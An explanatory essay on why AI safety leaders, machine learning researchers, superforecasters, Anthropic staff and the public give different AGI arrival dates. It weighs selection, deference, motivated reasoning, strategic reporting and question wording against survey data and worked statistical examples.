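# Social identity, career stakes and motivated reasoning in beliefs about when AGI will arrive

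## What is an AGI timeline, and who gives one?

An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. People disagree about what AGI means, but most use the term for an AI system that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as humans can. Leaders of the largest AI companies have named years in the late 2020s, while many computer scientists and economists expect AGI in the middle of the century or later. Governments, investors, charities and students choosing a career all have reason to care which estimates are right.

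People who have read the same papers and used the same models still disagree about when AGI will arrive, and they tend to give dates close to those of the people they work with. They may believe, or at least say, what suits their friends, employers or donors. But groups can also differ for innocent reasons, such as who joins them, what their members know, or how somebody worded the question. Both kinds of explanation apply to people who expect AGI soon and to people who don't.

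### The shape of a timeline

Most serious forecasters think of AGI's arrival as a probability distribution rather than a single year. They spread 100 percentage points of belief over the future, with some left for "much later" and "never". Here is an invented example for a forecaster at the start of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
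|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 23% |
| 2028 | 12% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 73% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 88% |
| After 2050, or never | 12% | – |

This forecaster's most likely single year for AGI, the mode, is 2027, even though they put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at less than 25%. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed. AGI cannot arrive before today but could be delayed almost indefinitely, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and then declines in a long tail. The same forecaster could therefore tell a journalist 2027 or 2030, depending on whether the journalist asked for the most likely year or the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving.

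In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the AGI timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The mode of Kokotajlo's distribution is 2028, though he gives only a 27% chance that AGI arrives by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo is a leading proponent of early dates, yet even he sees about a one in ten chance that AGI is more than 25 years away. Modes and medians are easy to confuse. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he and his colleague Eli Lifland complained that several newspapers had compared their old mode with newer figures based on medians.

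Because the distributions are so wide, people with very different medians can agree about a lot. Ord compares Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast for the automation of remote jobs with those of Ajeya Cotra, who built a well-known forecasting model for the funder Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Their medians are far apart, but their distributions overlap heavily. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar. It collected forecasts from 339 experts on matters such as AI's share of working hours, and found that disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation, while uncertainty within each expert's own forecast made up the other 49%.

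The meanings of "short" and "long" have also changed, as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described in her April 2025 essay *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people with short timelines saw a real chance of very advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a chance of just over 10% that it would arrive by 2036. Now 10 or 20 years counts as long. Ord's example of a long timeline is Erdil's, which has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

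### What counts as AGI

A date for "AGI" means little without a definition, because the people who give dates use the term for very different levels of capability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of the field, shows how much the definition can matter. It questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it.

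The forecast year for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 70 years later than the one for HLMI, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The FAOL respondents had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have brought the difficulties to mind. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". The form of the HLMI question also affected the answers. The 50% point was 17 years away when the researchers named a probability and asked for a year, and 34 years away when they named years and asked for probabilities.

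Like AGI, the abbreviation HLMI has more than one meaning. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used it for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than every task. In the survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), one sample considered machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while another considered the "every task" definition. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work such as plumbing.

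The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, set a stricter definition for its 2026 question on AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Panellists gave the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put only a 40% chance on this happening by 2050 (half of 80%), so their overall median would be later than 2050.

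The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of increasingly advanced milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the "automated coder" milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", is an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The group uses "AGI" for a still more capable AI, one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One person's forecasts for these milestones can be years apart. In January 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 for the automated coder and the start of 2035 for AGI.

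People who repeat a forecast date tend to leave out its conditions. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Until then, its members had not settled whether to assume this. Some did, but the group's published notes implied the opposite. A reader who took the figures as predictions about the actual world could easily have misread them.

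### Five communities

The AI safety field consists of researchers, policy workers and funders who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It has produced many of the best-known timeline models, and much of this work appears on blogs and forums rather than in academic journals.

Academic machine learning is the community that publishes peer-reviewed research on how machines learn. Its members know the technology firsthand, but Grace and colleagues note that expertise in AI research does not make someone an expert in forecasting AI.

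Economists study growth, wages and productivity, so they care less about when AGI first exists than about when it changes the economy. They have some historical reason to expect a delay between the two. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains trailed first adoption by two to four decades.

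Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Their staff see new systems before outsiders do, and their income depends on selling these systems. The AGI dates that reach the public come mostly from a few chief executives.

Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accuracy. Most of those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. That record concerns geopolitics, and nobody yet knows how well it carries over to an unprecedented technology. Benjamin Todd (2025) compared five types of expert on AGI dates and concluded that nobody is simply an expert on the question and that each group has different weaknesses.

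The communities overlap a good deal. Kokotajlo has worked for a frontier company and now belongs to the AI safety field. Lifland, his co-author on the scenario *AI 2027*, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research organisation, according to the note the two wrote to introduce the scenario. Companies employ safety researchers and many people who publish at the conferences from which Grace and colleagues drew their sample, so a survey of "academic" machine learning also covers people in industry.

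Funding also links the groups that give timelines. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. But the panel hardly serves a single camp. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent sceptic about sudden transformation by AI, co-wrote its report. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff also differed only slightly on most of the panel's early questions.

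### Five explanations for a gap

If two communities give median dates 20 years apart, they may simply have different information. A reader replying to Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. The reader wrote that perhaps the physicists had not kept up with AI, or perhaps people in technology circles do not know how hard physics is. If information is the cause, the gap should narrow once the two sides share what they know, and people who know both fields should give dates somewhere in between. Researchers at AI companies could also have private knowledge. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to their early dates because, if nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

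Selection and deference can produce a gap between groups' timelines without anyone weighing evidence badly. Selection occurs when people with certain views are more likely to join a group, stay in it or answer on its behalf. Deference means adopting a date because trusted others hold it, so a hundred matching forecasts may include only a few independent ones. Lifland's history has examples of both. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he discounted early dates because he thought people who expected AGI early were more likely to be drawn to AI and AI safety. In mid-2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035, partly, he recalls, because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. If selection explains a gap, members should have held unusual dates before they joined. With deference, their dates should move after they join and cluster around those of a few respected people, and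 many members should be unable to reconstruct the argument.

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. A professor who has spent 20 years on a rival method might find a flaw in every impressive result from language models, and a safety researcher whose job feels urgent only if AGI is near might accept the same results too readily. Psychologists call it identity-protective cognition when the motive is to keep one's standing in a group that holds a certain view. Members of the AI Futures Project concede that they may have chosen numbers for their model that confirmed what they already thought. They tried to prevent this by not looking at the model's results while choosing the numbers, though they admit to one exception.

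If motives drive the gap in timelines, people should scrutinize unwelcome findings more than welcome ones of the same quality, and sharing evidence should do little to bring the sides together. But uneven scrutiny does not prove a motive, because someone with good grounds for expecting AGI late should also check a surprising result more carefully. A better test is a case where a person's stake changes while the evidence stays the same.

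Strategic reporting means stating a date that differs from one's belief, or stressing one part of that belief, to influence an audience. An adviser with a median of 2040 who wants a budget for preparing might tell a minister, without necessarily lying, that AGI could come before the next election. Ord observes that both enthusiasts and people worried about catastrophe dwell on the next few years because so much would be at stake, while more cautious people dwell on the likelier later dates, and that a single distribution can support both. Signs of strategic reporting include a date that changes with the audience, or public statements that fit badly with private bets and anonymous answers. If people are only stressing different parts of similar beliefs, the gap between their answers should shrink when someone asks for the whole distribution.

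Finally, the groups may be answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and a measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. If different questions explain the gap, it should close when everyone answers the same precisely worded one, and a change of wording should move dates within a single community, as it did for HLMI and FAOL. Sarma and colleagues doubt that wording and information explain everything, because people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data. Their paper reviews other people's work and has no new data on this point.

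Several of these causes can operate in one person. A researcher at a frontier company who forecasts AGI in 2029 may have joined because she expected it soon. She may also see unreleased models, hear early dates from colleagues every day, own shares that an early date makes more valuable, and use her employer's definition of AGI. Her forecast fits all five explanations. The same can be true of a professor who forecasts 2070. The professor may have chosen a field where doubt about language models is common, know the models' failures in detail, trust colleagues who share the doubt, have a reputation that depends on it, and use a definition of AGI that includes physical work such as wiring a house.

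## How far apart are the communities' dates?

In the invented example, the company researcher forecasts 2029 and the professor forecasts 2070, a gap of 41 years. Surveys of real groups have found gaps ranging from three years to more than forty. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the surveyors asked and when.

### Safety leaders and the expert panel

In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for those who lead work on catastrophic risks, gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median was 2033 among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2030 according to 22% of them, and by 2035 according to 73%. On an optional question about the year by which they saw a 25% chance, the median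 of the 48 answers was 2030.

The question defined AGI as a system that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chose to use it. That includes a lot of physical work. Several respondents wrote that they gave later dates because of these jobs, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

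Attendees with earlier dates tended to see a higher risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but the correlation was only −0.25. Those whose date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Those with later dates leaned quite strongly towards putting in fewer.

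The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave much later dates. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly questions as the experts, so differences between the groups can't be due to wording. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert's year for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both medians are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both gave this an 80% chance.

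On the raw figures, the safety leaders' median is 17 years earlier than the experts' and 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. Even the latest date any of the 59 attendees gave, 2045, is earlier than both of those medians. Removing LEAP's condition widens the gap. Someone who shared the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and so would reach even odds around 2057, about 24 years after the safety leaders' median.

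Within LEAP the groups are much closer. Experts and superforecasters are three years apart on AGI and hardly differ on the near future. One question used a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, in hours of a human expert's time. The panel forecast the longest tasks that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, then eight months away. The medians were similar, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The medians for the year in which AI would manage eight-hour tasks were further apart, at 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

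Superforecasters gave the earliest dates on both of these longer-range questions. This is a little surprising because *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most.

The superforecasters may have been catching up with the experts. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP respondents forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved in nine months. The public's mean barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. If experts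 and superforecasters had differed mainly in what they knew, one would expect their forecasts to converge like this as evidence came in, but one would expect much the same pattern if the superforecasters were deferring to the experts.

### AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has used nearly the same words for a decade to ask researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about HLMI. In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a date of 2059 from 738 researchers, which AI Impacts later changed to 2060. The date had moved by only one or two years, despite six years of progress in AI.

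In October 2023, Grace and colleagues obtained an aggregate date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 13 years earlier than in the previous round. The date for the full automation of labour (FAOL) dropped from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts points out that the two rounds were only fourteen months apart, but ChatGPT came out between them. The sample also expanded from researchers who had published at two conferences to researchers who had published at six, so the newcomers could account for some of the shift. They are unlikely to account for most of it, given how little the earlier rounds had differed.

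A fourth round took place in 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The report's subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", reflects a shift toward earlier dates.

The largest gap between groups in any of these surveys is within academic machine learning. In 2016, Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years (about 2046) and North Americans in 74 (about 2090). AI Impacts grouped people by where they had studied as undergraduates, so the "Asian" group included many who had since moved elsewhere. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted respondents' dates. The two regional groups had published at the same conferences and answered the same question in the same survey, but their dates were 44 years apart, a far larger gap than the one between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts.

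This result doesn't fit a simple account in which a professional community sets its members' dates. National attitudes to technology may matter more than professional ones, or people in different countries may read "every task" differently. But this is one result from 352 people, split into smaller groups, and the headline dates of the later rounds pool all regions, so it supports only tentative conclusions.

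Industry staff and other experts agreed closely in LEAP's early waves, but this is weak evidence about the influence of employers, because the questions in those waves mostly concerned the next few years, and the LEAP groups tend to agree about that period anyway.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Anthropic, a frontier AI company, has also compared its own employees with outsiders. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They did not ask for an AGI date.

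The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations for 2030. 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. When Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied US growth rate in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff.

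Some of the difference comes from how the surveys were run. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, gives the details. The staff survey was an internal poll, while the public sample came from an online panel that people sign up for. Only half of the public sample got the questions about 2030. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". Counting the "don't knows" as people who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery lowers the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%, but a second public sample in September gave 44%. None of this comes close to closing the gap of 52 percentage points.

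Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories about it. Among members of the public who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time needed for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This is decent evidence that the two groups reason alike about jobs, but weaker evidence that experience caused the gap in their expectations, because Anthropic's employees also chose to work at an AI company and much of their work is programming, which AI does well.

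The main results, with the number of respondents in brackets where it applies, are these:

| Group | Date of survey | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders at the Summit (59) | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of the job roles of 2025 | Median 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Median 2047 |
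| AI researchers (352) | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| Asian respondents among them | 2016 | HLMI | About 2046 |
| North American respondents among them | 2016 | HLMI | About 2090 |
| AI researchers (738) | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI researchers (738) | 2022 | FAOL | 2164 |
| AI researchers (2,778) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers (2,778) | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |
| Anthropic staff (1,334) | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
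| US adults (10,980, half of them asked about 2030) | August 2026 | Same | 39% expect it |

### Why one date cannot simply be subtracted from another

The 17-year gap between the safety leaders' date of 2033 and the experts' date of 2050 doesn't directly measure their disagreement, because the two groups were dating different events. LEAP leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. It also allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a human worker, while the Summit question required it to be cheaper. In other respects LEAP is stricter, because the AI must be on sale and must excel in every mainly non-physical occupation, not just in nine roles out of ten.

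The answer to LEAP's question also depends on when the panel agrees that such a system exists, which could be after the technology arrives. Suppose a system meeting the definition goes on sale in 2040, but half the panel disputes for five years whether it outperforms good lawyers and surgeons' assistants. The right answer would then be 2045. A panellist who expects such a dispute should give a later date than one who considers only the technology.

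Nobody can tell from these two surveys how far the differences cancel out, but wording alone can have a very large effect. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI and FAOL dates are 69 years apart, about four times the raw gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts. Sarma and colleagues count such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

Unlike the HLMI and LEAP questions, the Summit question also had no assumptions attached, so attendees who feared a war or a government ban had to allow for that risk in their dates.

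The "expert dates" are also calculated differently. The Summit figure is the middle one of 59 answers. The AI Impacts figure takes more work to calculate, because each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2120. Analysts must fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The choice made in the second step can change the date. Suppose that three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 60%, 45% and 0%. Their average is 35%, but the middle answer is 45%, so an analyst who averages will report a later date for HLMI than one who takes the middle answer, from the same responses.

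Even the people who run a survey can misdescribe its questions. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow AI progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The pseudonymous critic titotal noticed that this summary did not match the question's framing, and the institute corrected it. Before the correction, anyone who compared the 23% with another group's probability was comparing two different things.

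Communities' dates are also hard to compare when the surveys were taken a few years apart, since researchers' dates for HLMI moved by 13 years between August 2022 and October 2023. The table's figures for early 2026 are already old. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the earliest of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought it likely to arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The attendees of the February summit and the LEAP panel in the spring gave their dates before that estimate was available.

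Comparisons within a single survey avoid most of these problems, because everyone answers the same question at about the same time. The gaps they show vary widely. Experts and superforecasters are three years apart on AGI, Anthropic's staff and the public are far apart on 2030, and Asian and North American researchers were 44 years apart in 2016. The most important gap for this subject, between the safety field and everyone else, has to be estimated from different surveys. It is probably real, because the safety leaders' answers all fall before the LEAP medians even though their definition included the physical jobs that LEAP left out. But the estimate of 17 or 24 years could easily be off by a decade. A better estimate would require asking both groups the same question in the same month.

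### Disagreement inside each group

The medians also don't show that safety leaders agree with one another about when AGI will arrive far more than AI researchers do. The middle half of the safety leaders' answers spans only five years. One reader of the Summit results estimated, from a graph in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, that the middle half of the researchers' own 50% dates ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120.

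The definition may account for part of this difference. The researchers had to consider every task or every occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate could delay their date by decades, while a 90% threshold lets people ignore the hardest jobs. But the definition seems unlikely to explain why one spread is more than 75 years and the other is five. The Summit's attendees were also a much narrower group than the researchers who published at six conferences, and they read and talk to one another.

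People can have almost identical median dates and still each be unsure which century is right. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for the arrival of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. The Summit survey asked only for the 25% and 50% years, so it could not capture the late tail, where most of that uncertainty lies.

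LEAP asks for enough of each person's distribution to separate disagreement from uncertainty. The usual way to do this is to average all the individual distributions into one pooled distribution and then split its variance, a measure of how widely it is spread:

variance of the pooled forecast = variance of the individuals' mean forecasts + average variance of the individuals' own distributions

The first term on the right is disagreement between people, and the second is each person's own uncertainty. The second term is zero if everyone is certain, even when they all name different years, and the first is zero if everyone gives the same broad distribution.

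Murphy and colleagues found the nearly even split among LEAP experts on questions other than AGI dates, and it might well be different for AGI dates. Still, the result limits how much group loyalty or self-interest could explain on the questions they studied. If such motives caused every disagreement between the experts, removing those motives would reduce the variance by about half. Because a forecast's width is proportional to the square root of its variance, the pooled forecast would still be about 70% as wide as before.

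## Could the gaps come from who joins each community?

Everyone who answered the Summit survey had already chosen to work on catastrophic risks. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to make that choice than someone who expects it in 2032. People in the safety field would therefore probably give early dates even if they never influenced one another and weighed all the evidence fairly. The same selection effect applies to any group that people join partly because of what they believe about AI.

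### How selection moves an average

Suppose that the AGI dates of a large, well-informed population follow a bell curve with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years, so that about two thirds of people name a year between 2035 and 2065. Suppose also that people join the safety field only if their date is before 2040. About a quarter of the population qualifies, and the average date of those who join is:

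members' average = μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here μ is the population mean (2050), σ is the standard deviation (15), and z is the cutoff's distance from the mean in standard deviations, (2040 − 2050) / 15 = −0.67. The height of the standard bell curve at that point, φ(z), is 0.319, and the share of people below it, Φ(z), is 0.252. The members' average is 2050 − 15 × 1.265, or about 2031. Everyone else averages about 2056. A survey would find a gap of 25 years between the two groups, though nobody reasoned badly or changed their mind. The example doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

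Selection also makes the members look more united. The middle half of their dates spans about 10 years, compared with 20 in the whole population. This could partly explain why the Summit attendees' dates were so close together, although the middle half of those dates spanned only five years.

Real careers have no such strict cutoff. If people with dates before 2040 are three times as likely to join as everyone else, the members' average date is about 2044, only six years earlier than the population's. The average would fall to 2033 only if people with those earlier dates were roughly 35 times as likely to join. Weaker selection would be enough if the population's dates were more spread out, as real AI researchers' dates are.

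People also leave. Imagine a hundred members who all expect AGI in 2040. Over the next few years, half move their date to 2030 and half to 2050, so the average stays at 2040. If 30 of the 2050 group then lose interest and find other work, the average of the remaining 70 is about 2036. An outsider would see the community's average move four years earlier, even though the average across the original hundred had not changed.

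Departures can push academic machine learning the other way, toward later AGI dates. Some people in the safety field urge anyone worried about AI to stay out of research that makes AI more capable. One critic of this advice pointed out on a forum that if worried people follow it, the remaining researchers will tend to agree that there is nothing to worry about. The critic was writing about risk, but if worried people also tend to expect AGI sooner, their departure would leave researchers who tend to expect it later.

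### How large is the bias?

AI Impacts has tried to estimate this selection effect. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the date a person predicts for AGI depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. Both groups should therefore predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge of AI.

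To check this, AI Impacts used a collection of public predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how its staff removed duplicates and survey results, added a few predictions and ended up with 65. They converted each statement into a year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI would probably exist. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for statements made since 2000:

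| Group | Statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The groups with the most reason to be optimistic did give the earliest dates. AI Impacts treats the gap of roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers as an upper bound on the selection bias between them. Wishful thinking and other biases would probably also make AGI researchers' dates earlier, so selection would explain less of the gap. Most of the selection bias should be in the AGI researchers' dates, because they are the smaller group. In the bell-curve example, likewise, the dates of the quarter who joined were on average 19 years earlier than the population average, while those of the three quarters who stayed out were six years later.

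But the bound holds only if no other effect makes AGI researchers' dates later. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is, they will give later dates than their optimism alone would suggest, and the effect of selection could be larger than the gap that remains. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could move dates either way, and that it could explain the gap without any bias, since AGI researchers may have knowledge that others lack and that leads them to expect AGI sooner.

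The data are also limited. The predictions were spread over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers made theirs earlier than the other AI researchers did. The method for converting statements into years is crude. For example, someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, even if they expect it much sooner.

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, offers a better comparison because everyone answered the same question. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median of 2040, while members of a Greek association of AI researchers and a sample of the 100 most cited authors in AI both gave 2050. The AGI group's earlier date fits the selection account, since its members were committed to pursuing general intelligence directly, but the ten-year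 gap is only half of AI Impacts' upper bound. Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy, gave 2048, slightly earlier than the technical researchers. One would expect a later date from this group if a sceptical outlook reliably produced late dates.

People's views on when AGI will arrive may also have little effect on whether they become AI researchers. Grace and colleagues report that the gap between Asian and North American respondents recurred in 2022 and 2023, which makes the 2016 result much less likely to be a fluke.

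### Who answers the question

Selection can also happen within a profession, if some members are more likely than others to make public predictions. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, the surveyed dates were about a decade later on average. People may be more likely to volunteer a prediction when they have something exciting to say. But the gap did not appear in every group. One set of AI researchers gave a median of 2062 when surveyed, compared with 2051 in public statements by similar people, while a set of AGI researchers gave 2031 when surveyed and 2033 in public.

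Surveys also have a selection problem, because most people don't answer them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. If many other sceptics also declined, the survey would have missed many late dates. Müller and Bostrom therefore picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and pressed them by email to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than was typical of that group, while the one from the philosophy conference gave a date 55 years later than that group's median. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports no sign that non-respondents leaned towards later dates, but three people are too few to settle the question.

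Later surveyors took more precautions. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the topic and offered $50 for taking part. Only 15% of the people they contacted in 2023 responded, but response rates were similar across most groups. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so the sample can't have been mainly people with a cause to promote. Respondents from the two conferences covered in 2022 had opinions very similar to those of the whole 2023 sample, so the newly added venues don't explain the earlier date for HLMI.

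In the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities, but the researchers saw no worrying bias overall. However, comparing citation counts and employers can miss differences in belief. For example, a professor who finds talk of human-level AI silly might ignore the survey invitation, while an equally cited professor who doesn't might respond.

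Studies of the safety field usually begin with people who already take the danger seriously. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of safety experts, approached only people who were at least somewhat convinced that AI could pose an existential risk. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample also lacked a faction within the field that many interviewees criticised.

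One safety researcher objected that the Summit survey's organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views common in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and that supplied many of the safety field's members. The attendees then received memos by some of the most central people in that circle and answered a poll, and the results were presented as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

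The organiser who replied accepted that the guests leaned towards a particular outlook, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but thought the critic had exaggerated the memos' influence. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did poorly. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, though the organiser did not have full data on this.

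The guest list is a more serious problem for the AGI dates than the memos are. The critic objected that the memos promoted work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which has little to do with when AGI arrives. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less motivation to become safety leaders, and that those who worry mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The published answers also come only from attendees who agreed to share them. The median of 2033 is good evidence of what people in this circle believe, but we can't tell from it how much of their belief in an early date they already held when they joined.

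### When ten forecasts are really one

Suppose a forecaster publishes a date of 2032, and forecasts of this kind typically miss by ten years. If nine other people work out their own dates independently, the average of all ten will typically miss by about three years, because their errors partly cancel. If the nine adopt the first forecaster's date, the average will still miss by ten. Someone who hears 2032 from all ten will probably feel much surer of it than they should.

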